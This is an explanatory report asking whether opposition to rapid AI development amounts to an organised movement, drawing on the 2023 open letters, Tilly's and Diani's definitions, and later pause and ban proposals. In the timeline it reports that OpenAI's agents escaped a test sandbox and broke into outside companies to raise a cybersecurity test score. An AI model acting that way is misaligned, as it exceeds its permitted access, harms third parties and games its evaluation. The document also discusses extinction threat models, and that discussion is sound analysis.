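# Whether public pushback against rapid AI development has been organised

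## What is being opposed, and what would make the opposition a movement?

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have tried to slow, pause or stop the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists have signed open letters, and campaigners have founded protest groups and marched. Hollywood writers and actors have gone on strike, partly over AI. Residents have fought plans for data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the US government for ways to slow their own industry. People who follow this closely disagree on whether it amounts to an organised movement.

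The evidence for an organised movement is mixed. Unease is common. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by the Miami Herald, 55% of American adults saw AI as a force for harm rather than good. There are also plenty of letters and groups, but few large crowds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put one London rally in November 2026 at around 1,000 people and a march two weeks later in the hundreds. Much of the resistance happens away from the street. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era* describes artists who "poison" their files to damage any model built on them, and web developers who trap AI companies' data-gathering programs in endless mazes of pages. These artists and developers can act without knowing of each other. The article also counts Windows users, on more than a billion devices, who refuse to upgrade to a version with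 AI built in, but this is a stretch because people put off upgrades for many reasons.

Observers have described the opposition to rapid AI development in very different terms. In June 2025 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) that no movement existed, only "disparate and localized" episodes that had yet to connect. A later report from the same lab, the subject of the University of Birmingham's *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, refers to a movement in its title. In February 2026 The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026) conceded at the start that the opposition was "not one big organized thing". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* used the phrase "nascent AI protest coalition" for a London protest early that year. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured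 AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described the protests as fake. The political term for this is astroturf, a campaign that a hidden sponsor creates and directs to look like spontaneous public action.

Some groups are called movements, either by themselves or by others. In *Let People Control AI*, the British campaign Pull The Plug calls itself "a non-violent grassroots movement". When Humans First started up in early 2026, the Contentious Politics of AI network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) announced this single organisation as a new "social movement". The American sociologist Charles Tilly (2004) observed in *Social Movements, 1768-2004* that the term has attractive overtones, so people who approve of some popular action tend to call it a movement whether or not it is one. Calling opposition "manufactured" discredits it instead, and neither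 label is much use without a test for when it applies.

### What "rapid" means to the people who object

A modern AI model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During a training run, the model learns from data as thousands of specialised chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months, until it gets good at predicting text or carrying out tasks. Release and use come afterwards. A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is now far from the frontier. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as writing and running software, with little or no human direction between steps.

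The releases and disclosures that drew the strongest reactions came in this order:

- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a capable language model in front of anyone with a web browser.
- On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful, a letter that *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) credits with starting a global debate and not with any pause.
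- During 2025 the companies began selling agents to the public. OpenAI's Operator, in January, could work a web browser for its user; Claude Code, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic released in February, could write and run programs.
- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and only a closed network of partners got access. Anthropic later released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5.
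- On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. They did it, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

People who are angry about an AI release are not always angry about the pace of development. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Fable 5 came out, developers and researchers were furious that Anthropic had weakened the model's help with AI research without telling users. They objected to a hidden limit on what the model would do, which is close to the opposite of asking for slower development.

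Even people who want a slower pace mean different things by "rapid". Safety campaigners, whose main fear is that humans will lose control of AI or go extinct, worry about how fast the newest models gain abilities, and most of all about AI doing the research that produces its own successors. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees from July 2026, starts from that worry. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much faster progress would then go. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years.

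Ethics campaigners, who are moved chiefly by present harms such as job loss, surveillance, bias and the copying of creative work, mostly oppose the speed at which companies and governments push AI into ordinary life. Pull The Plug objects to misinformation, invasions of privacy, the taking of copyrighted work and the spread of data centres, and complains that nobody gave the public a say. Some opponents are concerned with how fast data centres are being built. In Virginia, nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists gathered to voice their fears about data centres, according to the abstract of Chow and Booth's *The People vs. AI* (2026). A new training method that made frontier models twice as capable on the same hardware would alarm safety campaigners but would not affect a Virginian's complaint about a data centre next door.

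Others argue that AI development is, if anything, too slow. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," a claim that Molnar (2026) quotes in order to reject in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. The argument is that AI will prevent deaths from disease and accidents, so people will die during each month of delay whom faster development would have saved. Safety campaigners can accept this and still want to wait, because a delay would forfeit only the benefits AI would have brought in the meantime, whereas extinction would forfeit all of them. Whether someone favours waiting depends mostly on how likely they think extinction is and whether they think waiting would make it less likely. The argument has less force against ethics campaigners, who object to how AI's benefits and harms are distributed.

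### Pause, moratorium, ban and pacing

Opponents of rapid development also want different things done about it, and four words for the remedy often get mixed up.

A pause is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level, with a date or condition for resuming. The level can be that of an existing model, as in the March 2023 letter, or a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can also pause on its own. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July 2026 break-ins forced the company to pause its model training.

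A moratorium is a pause imposed by law. Campaigners use the word for pauses in both training models and building data centres. A county that stops construction for a year does not affect a training run in the next state. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the November 2026 rally in London, was demanding a moratorium on advanced AI systems, which is separate from a halt to data-centre construction.

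A ban is a prohibition with no end date, though it may name conditions for lifting it. The difference between a moratorium and a ban has long bothered campaigners. When the US Department of Defense restricted fully autonomous weapons in a 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed it as in effect the world's first moratorium on such weapons, but said it was not a permanent solution.

Pacing, the mildest of the four, means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development without necessarily stopping it. It is the only one with much support inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Someone can therefore sign for pacing while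 opposing every proposed pause, so a count that combines such people with marchers who want a ban does not measure agreement.

### Organised opposition before 2022

People had organised against particular uses of AI well before ChatGPT. The best-developed case is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which works for a treaty to prohibit and regulate weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. According to Stop Killer Robots, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations set it up at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it publicly the following April. Several of the founders had already helped to win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, the campaign now has more than 300 member organisations across more than 75 countries, and a steering committee takes the main decisions. Workers have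 organised too. In 2018 Google employees revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* records that Google then announced it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In 2019 local campaigners persuaded San Francisco to stop its own agencies using facial recognition. Waging Nonviolence credits that ban to outrage over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, but the arrest came the year after. None of these campaigners was trying to hold back the general capability of AI models.

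### Tilly's test: what people do in public

For Tilly, a social movement is a particular way of doing politics, which people in western Europe and North America put together in the later eighteenth century. It combines three elements. One is a campaign, "a sustained, organized public effort making collective claims on target authorities". Those authorities need not be governments; owners of property count, if what they do affects the welfare of many people. Another is a repertoire, meaning a mix of familiar methods such as founding associations, holding meetings and marches, petitioning, and making statements to the press. The remaining element is a set of public displays of four qualities, which Tilly abbreviates to WUNC:

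- worthiness, which people show through sober behaviour, neat clothes, or the presence of clergy and of mothers with children;
- unity, through matching badges or costumes, singing, and marching in ranks;
- numbers, through headcounts, full streets and signatures on petitions;
- commitment, through turning out in bad weather, resisting repression, or making a visible sacrifice.

A movement combines several elements and sustains them over time, so no single element is enough. A one-time petition or mass meeting is not a campaign, however many people take part, because a campaign has to outlast any one event. The repertoire alone does not make a movement either, since trade unions and election candidates use much of it too.

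Crowd size is one of Tilly's four displays, and he sets no minimum for it, so a news report that "only a thousand people came" is relevant but not decisive. The T-shirts that Eastman put in a headline beside the word "manufactured" are poor evidence that a protest was manufactured, because matching outfits are one of the most common ways for movements to show unity. Supporting a charge of astroturfing requires evidence of a hidden sponsor who created the campaign and directs it.

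### Diani's test: who is connected to whom

Tilly's test doesn't cover how the people involved are connected to one another, which the word "organised" seems to require. In *The concept of social movement*, the sociologist Mario Diani (1992) looked for common ground among the definitions then in use, including an early one of Tilly's. He concluded that a social movement is a network of informal interactions among many individuals, groups or organisations that are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity.

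Collective identity is the most important part of what makes opposition a movement. It is a sense among separate people and groups that they are on the same side, and it lasts beyond one campaign. Opponents and onlookers must also see them as one side. Factions can still fight at any time, and Diani treats the shared identity as a temporary bargain that members must keep renegotiating. It can also survive years without protests.

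By this standard, a movement does not need disruptive protest, though people often include it in the definition. Nor does it need loose organisation, since churches, union branches and even political parties can belong to one. But no single organisation can be a movement. Pull The Plug and Humans First might each be part of one, but neither could be a movement alone, however it describes itself. A coalition is not a movement either, because its members pool effort for a particular goal and owe each other nothing further once they have won or lost.

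The two sociologists partly disagree about what a movement is. Tilly says it consists of the campaigning, and warns against confusing it with the organisations and networks behind it. Diani says the network itself is the movement, provided there is also a conflict and an identity. A string of well-attended marches by groups that cannot stand each other could therefore fit Tilly's definition well and Diani's badly. A tight circle of like-minded activists who rarely appear in public would fit Diani's well but not Tilly's.

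### Six kinds of collective action

Mario Diani later made the definition measurable. *Organizations, Coalitions, and Movements* (2004), which he wrote with Ivano Bison, sorts collective action into six types according to whether the participants are in conflict with named opponents, whether dense informal networks connect them, and whether they share a collective identity that extends beyond their own organisation.

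| Type | Conflict with named opponents | Dense informal networks | Shared collective identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social movement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflictual coalition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conflictual organisation | Yes | No | No, loyalty is to the single organisation |
| Consensus movement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus coalition | No | Yes | No |
| Consensus organisation | No | No | No, loyalty is to the single organisation |

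Jubilee 2000, an example from outside AI, campaigned for the cancellation of poor countries' debts, against the governments and banks that held them. One of its organisers, whom Tilly quotes, described self-governing campaigns in 68 countries that shared goals, symbols, information and "a tremendous sense of solidarity". On that account it was a social movement, though an organiser is not a neutral source on its solidarity.

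Diani gives the example of informal citizens' groups protesting against a new motorway. They have an opponent and they work together. If they go their separate ways once the road is built or cancelled, they were a conflictual coalition. If they see the road as one battle in a longer struggle over the environment, and feel that they belong with people fighting other roads elsewhere, the same protest is part of a social movement, although an onlooker could not tell the difference.

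In Bangladesh, teachers, religious leaders, village doctors and auxiliary police promoted a simple rehydration treatment to save children with diarrhoea, and a newspaper editor called the effort a social movement. It had no opponents, which puts it in the lower half of the table. It was most likely a consensus coalition, because there is little sign that the doctors and the police came to think of themselves as one group. Tilly, using a different test, also found it a borderline case.

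The basic way to measure an informal network is to ask each organisation whom it works with, then compare the ties that exist with all those that could. Diani and Bison did this for voluntary organisations concerned with the environment, ethnic minorities and social exclusion, 124 in Glasgow and 134 in Bristol. The Glasgow organisations alone form 7,626 possible pairs.

Because there are so many possible pairs of organisations, the share that work together can look tiny and is easy to misread. An organisation with three partners out of a possible 123 has only about 2.4% of the ties it could have. Any group has time for only a limited number of serious partners, so the percentage falls as the number of groups in the study rises, and no fixed percentage separates a sparse network from a dense one. Researchers can instead compare cities, or compare one cluster of groups with the rest. Joint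 projects are also weak evidence of a shared identity, since two organisations can work together for years without one. Showing a shared identity requires other evidence, such as activists who belong to several groups at once, or members who describe themselves as part of something larger than the group they joined.

Diani and Bison admit that no real case fits any one of their types fully. A single campaign usually contains several. A motorway blockade, for example, may include a dozen veterans of earlier road protests, who know each other well and will be at the next one, and three hundred residents who want this road moved and have no plans after that.

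## What did the open letters of 2023 ask for, and what followed?

The first large public attempt to slow AI development after ChatGPT was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public about a week later. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else learned of the letter only when asked to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

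### A pause of at least six months

The letter called on every AI lab to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least 6 months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies. If they could not arrange that quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. ChatGPT and other products would have stayed on the market, and most AI research could have continued. Russell told the World Economic Forum that some people had misread the letter as a ban on research, when its point was that regulation had fallen behind the technology.

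During the pause, the labs were to work with independent experts on shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make new models safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They were also to help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, require watermarks on synthetic media, establish liability for harm caused by AI and fund safety research. The institute said in its FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and presented the pause as a way to build the political will for it.

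The limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also vague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what would count. The institute suggested a compute threshold but did not say where to set it, and OpenAI had kept secret how much computation went into GPT-4.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, thought a pause was impractical. BCS's *Helping AI grow up* argues that nobody could make every government and organisation comply, so a pause might give bad actors an advantage, and that it would delay research on climate change and disease. The Future of Life Institute answered this kind of worry about bad actors by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is a reasonable answer for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter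 asked for "at least" six, and the institute expected the work to take longer. The objection about climate and disease is weaker, since most of that research probably did not depend on training anything larger than GPT-4.

### How many people signed

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September, when it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a figure of over 50,000 in less than two months, which does not fit the institute's counts. The institute's numbers are safer to use because it kept the list.

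Some of the early signatures were fake. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and others then added the names of people who had never signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* passes on a report that the fakes included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute had to remove signatures, Tech Policy Press reported, and then began to verify new ones. But its FAQs vouched only for the names at the top of the list, so the total is a rough guide to support.

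### Why they signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023. They wanted to know whether the experts on the list believed what they had signed. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publishing the letter. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and spoke to 21 signatories, from retired academics to chief executives.

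Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. Most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

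The signatories mostly wanted attention from companies, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he admitted nobody could tell whether they had slowed down. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

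They also feared different things, though all of them believed AI was moving too fast. Struckman and Kupiec heard worries about misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

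Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and biased. About three in four of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. The tens of thousands who signed later, without a personal invitation, could well have meant the request more literally. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president and one of the organisers, told The Guardian (2023) that he too had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

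### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It did not call for a pause, a law or any other specific action.

The centre deliberately left out policy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted experts to be able to sign together even if they disagreed about particular risks and how to prevent them. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), similarly says that people find it hard to speak up about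 the most severe risks. The centre first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed.

More than 350 people in the field signed the May statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people from those companies had signed the March letter, though three DeepMind researchers did. No leaders from Meta signed the May statement, and Fortune (2023) noted that Musk and Wozniak didn't either. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, signed both texts. Bill McKibben, a prominent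 environmentalist who signed the statement, told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

The company heads gave up nothing by signing, since they could agree that the risk was a global priority and keep training new models. Roose mentions that Altman had proposed licences for the makers of the most advanced models and an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. It is unknown whether the other signatories wanted these measures, because the statement did not mention them.

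### The quarrel with ethics campaigners

The first footnote of the March letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March, three days after the letter's release, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do and distracted people from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and called it a dangerous ideology.

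Gebru and colleagues also wanted different remedies. They wanted companies to be required to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted people whom AI already affects, including gig workers, artists and immigrants at automated borders, to have a say. They rejected the idea that AI development was a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". A six-month pause would do little to achieve these aims if the companies then resumed on the same terms.

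Musk's funding of the institute added to the suspicion. According to PC Gamer, his foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

The letter raises propaganda and job losses and asks for liability when AI causes harm, so the charge that it addressed none of the existing harms goes too far. But the letter leaves out the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies and the artists whose work those companies copied. In its FAQs, dated the same day as the criticism, the institute called present harms "deeply concerning" and pointed to its support for the European Union's draft AI law. It saw no need to choose between the two sets of problems. Some signatories agreed, so a signature was a poor guide to which harms someone cared about. Winfield, for example, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in poorer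 countries.

Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, made a related complaint about the May statement, calling it open interference with regulation, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Measuring the Machine*. She worried that asking for regulation can itself disrupt it. Legislators who spend their time on future superintelligence, for example, may have less of it for products already on sale, which would suit the companies selling them. This is a fair suspicion about Altman, whose proposed licences would have applied to the most advanced models, but it does not explain why Hinton signed, since he had just given up his job at Google. The Center for AI Safety said in the press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling.

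Johnson has since argued that the split between safety and ethics researchers comes from different ideas of what an AI model is. Safety researchers tend to treat a model as a device whose abilities they can measure from its outputs, while ethics researchers see it as part of a society, carrying that society's values and inequalities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a more hopeful account. It cites "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as common ground, which is hard to reconcile with the reply from Gebru and her colleagues. Its other example is more convincing, because ethics researchers who call for transparency and safety researchers who call for interpretability both want people to be able to understand what goes on inside a model.

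### What happened during the six months

The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not offer this as a concession, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, and Time reports that Hendrycks became its safety adviser. A year after the letter, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) found that companies had instead invested vast sums in the infrastructure to train even larger models. Tegmark told The Guardian that no one paused because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The letter had anticipated this problem by asking all the key companies to stop together, but it gave them no way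 to check that the others had stopped.

Politicians responded more than companies did. Leading members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law answered the letter with a statement calling for a global summit, according to *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* by the German think tank SNV. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation. In July, Russell proposed basic safety requirements to the Senate and warned of risks up to human extinction, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*.

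The British government planned an AI safety summit for November. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that this process was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI. Axios noted that this was a subtle change from asking for a six-month pause (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

It is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. In its September release, the institute pointed to a stronger European draft law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The best evidence of influence is the European statement, because the politicians were replying directly to the letter. For the hearings and meetings, the evidence is little more than timing. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and with millions of people using ChatGPT, politicians had reason to hold hearings even without the letters.

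### What a letter can organise

Within days, an open letter can show that many respected people share a worry, even if they agree on little else, and make it safer for others to voice it. But a letter that such a varied group will sign commits them to almost nothing. The interviews show that this was true of the March letter, and the May statement was designed to ask for little commitment.

Signing also does little to connect people with one another. Most signatories of the March letter had dealt only with the institute, had not helped word the letter and had no task afterwards. The institute remained active, as Tilly's test requires, and organised another statement, on superintelligence, in October 2025, but this shows only that one organisation persisted.

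Neither text named an opponent. The institute thought the leading companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and three of their chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Because they named no opponent, the signatories come closest to a consensus coalition in Diani and Bison's scheme, though they also lacked dense ties.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* excludes manifestos from its 43 cases of people contesting AI, on the grounds that they lack actionable demands or do not engage with specific actors. This criterion rules out the May statement. The March letter did make a demand of a handful of companies, but the institute could not enforce it. The institute could not inspect training runs, and the signatories had not promised a boycott or a work stoppage if the companies refused. Few signatories worked at the leading companies, unlike the employees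 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, so most had no labour to withhold.

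## What would a pause on training stop, and how have the demands changed?

The letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. Since then, campaigners have mostly asked for a stop that lasts until scientists, the public or a government agency agree that it can end.

### From six months to no date

PauseAI (2024) kept the letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", but dropped the six-month duration. Its policy proposal would stop companies from training such models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It also adds figures that the letter lacked. A model is over the limit if it has more than a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its expected abilities exceed GPT-4's.

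PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies would need the agency's approval for releases and for new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so that threshold would cover almost every language model trained, including some small enough to run on a phone. The pause might also be permanent, because PauseAI accepts that controlling very capable AI may be impossible and holds that nobody should ever train it if so.

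In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the best-known case for an open-ended ban, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can choose the goals of an AI made with present methods, because training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody understands. They conclude that a superintelligence would develop its own goals and kill everyone in pursuing them, whoever had built it. If they are right, neither a six-month pause nor helping the most careful company build superintelligence first would prevent this. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little.

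Their colleague Aaron Scher had outlined a treaty the month before in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research, to give people time to work out how to develop AI safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book. Its notes reject a milder plan, which is to prepare the means of shutting AI research down and use them later if necessary, on the grounds that matters are "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not get any clearer before it is too late.

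PauseAI had dropped the end date from its proposed pause at least a year before the book, so the book was not the only source of the shift from demanding a pause to demanding a ban. But the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, asked for a prohibition five weeks after the book came out.

### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. The only other text is a short preamble, which describes the great gains in health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then lists fears about superintelligence, from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction.

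Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed, as they had one or both of the 2023 texts. Less predictable signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Religious leaders also signed. The Center for AI Safety, which is not a neutral source, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

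The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's count reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign group Ekō's site. It later passed 100,000, about three times the institute's count for its 2023 letter.

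In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which counts people with no firm view as opponents.

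The prohibition called for in the 2025 statement covers less than the pause called for in the 2023 letter. The letter would have stopped every training run beyond GPT-4. Under the statement, read literally, a company could keep training larger models as long as none of them was superintelligent. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a ban that works would have to start well below that level, and the institute did not say where. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was among those who complained that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus give people a reason to work out the details. MIRI had already begun to do so.

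### "Freeze AI" and the bill in Congress

In 2026 American protesters took up the word "freeze". Irreplaceable called a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including the Women's March and the union National Nurses United. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. The slogan doesn't specify which models the freeze would cover or who would check. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the one for a nuclear freeze, which by its count brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. The nuclear campaign had more exact terms, asking both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons in a way that each could verify.

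A bill from two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is more specific. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the threshold much lower than the October statement's, and a court might find that companies already sell AI that meets it. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several AI company employees supported the bill and that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

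Some campaigners ask for a slowdown rather than a pause. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a statement from popular video makers such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

| Demand | Scope | Trigger | Duration | Condition for resuming | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of AI models | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None; labs were to agree on safety protocols in the meantime | The companies, or governments if they failed to act |
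| PauseAI's proposal, 2024 | Training and release of general AI models | Over 10¹² parameters, over 10²⁵ operations, or expected to exceed GPT-4 | No date, possibly for ever | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | International agency under a treaty |
| MIRI's treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | A limit on the size of training runs | No date | A way to develop AI safely | International monitoring body |
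| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None given | No date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | None named |
| "Freeze AI Now", 2026 | AI development | None given | No date | Guardrails from the public and Congress | Congress, by implication |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence (ban) and advanced AI (pause) | For the ban, matching humans across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Ban permanent; pause has no date | For the pause, a working agency with clear rules | New federal agency |

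### How a cap on training would work

Most detailed plans for a pause begin with a compute threshold, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before the run starts, while no one can test a model until it has been trained.

The number of operations needed to train a model is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change that parameter. A model with 10¹² parameters that learns from 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times PauseAI's limit.

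Once governments had set a threshold, they would need to find the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the run above would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. That many chips, and the electricity they use, would be hard to hide. PauseAI points out that the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised, so inspectors could start at the few factories that make them and track where the chips go.

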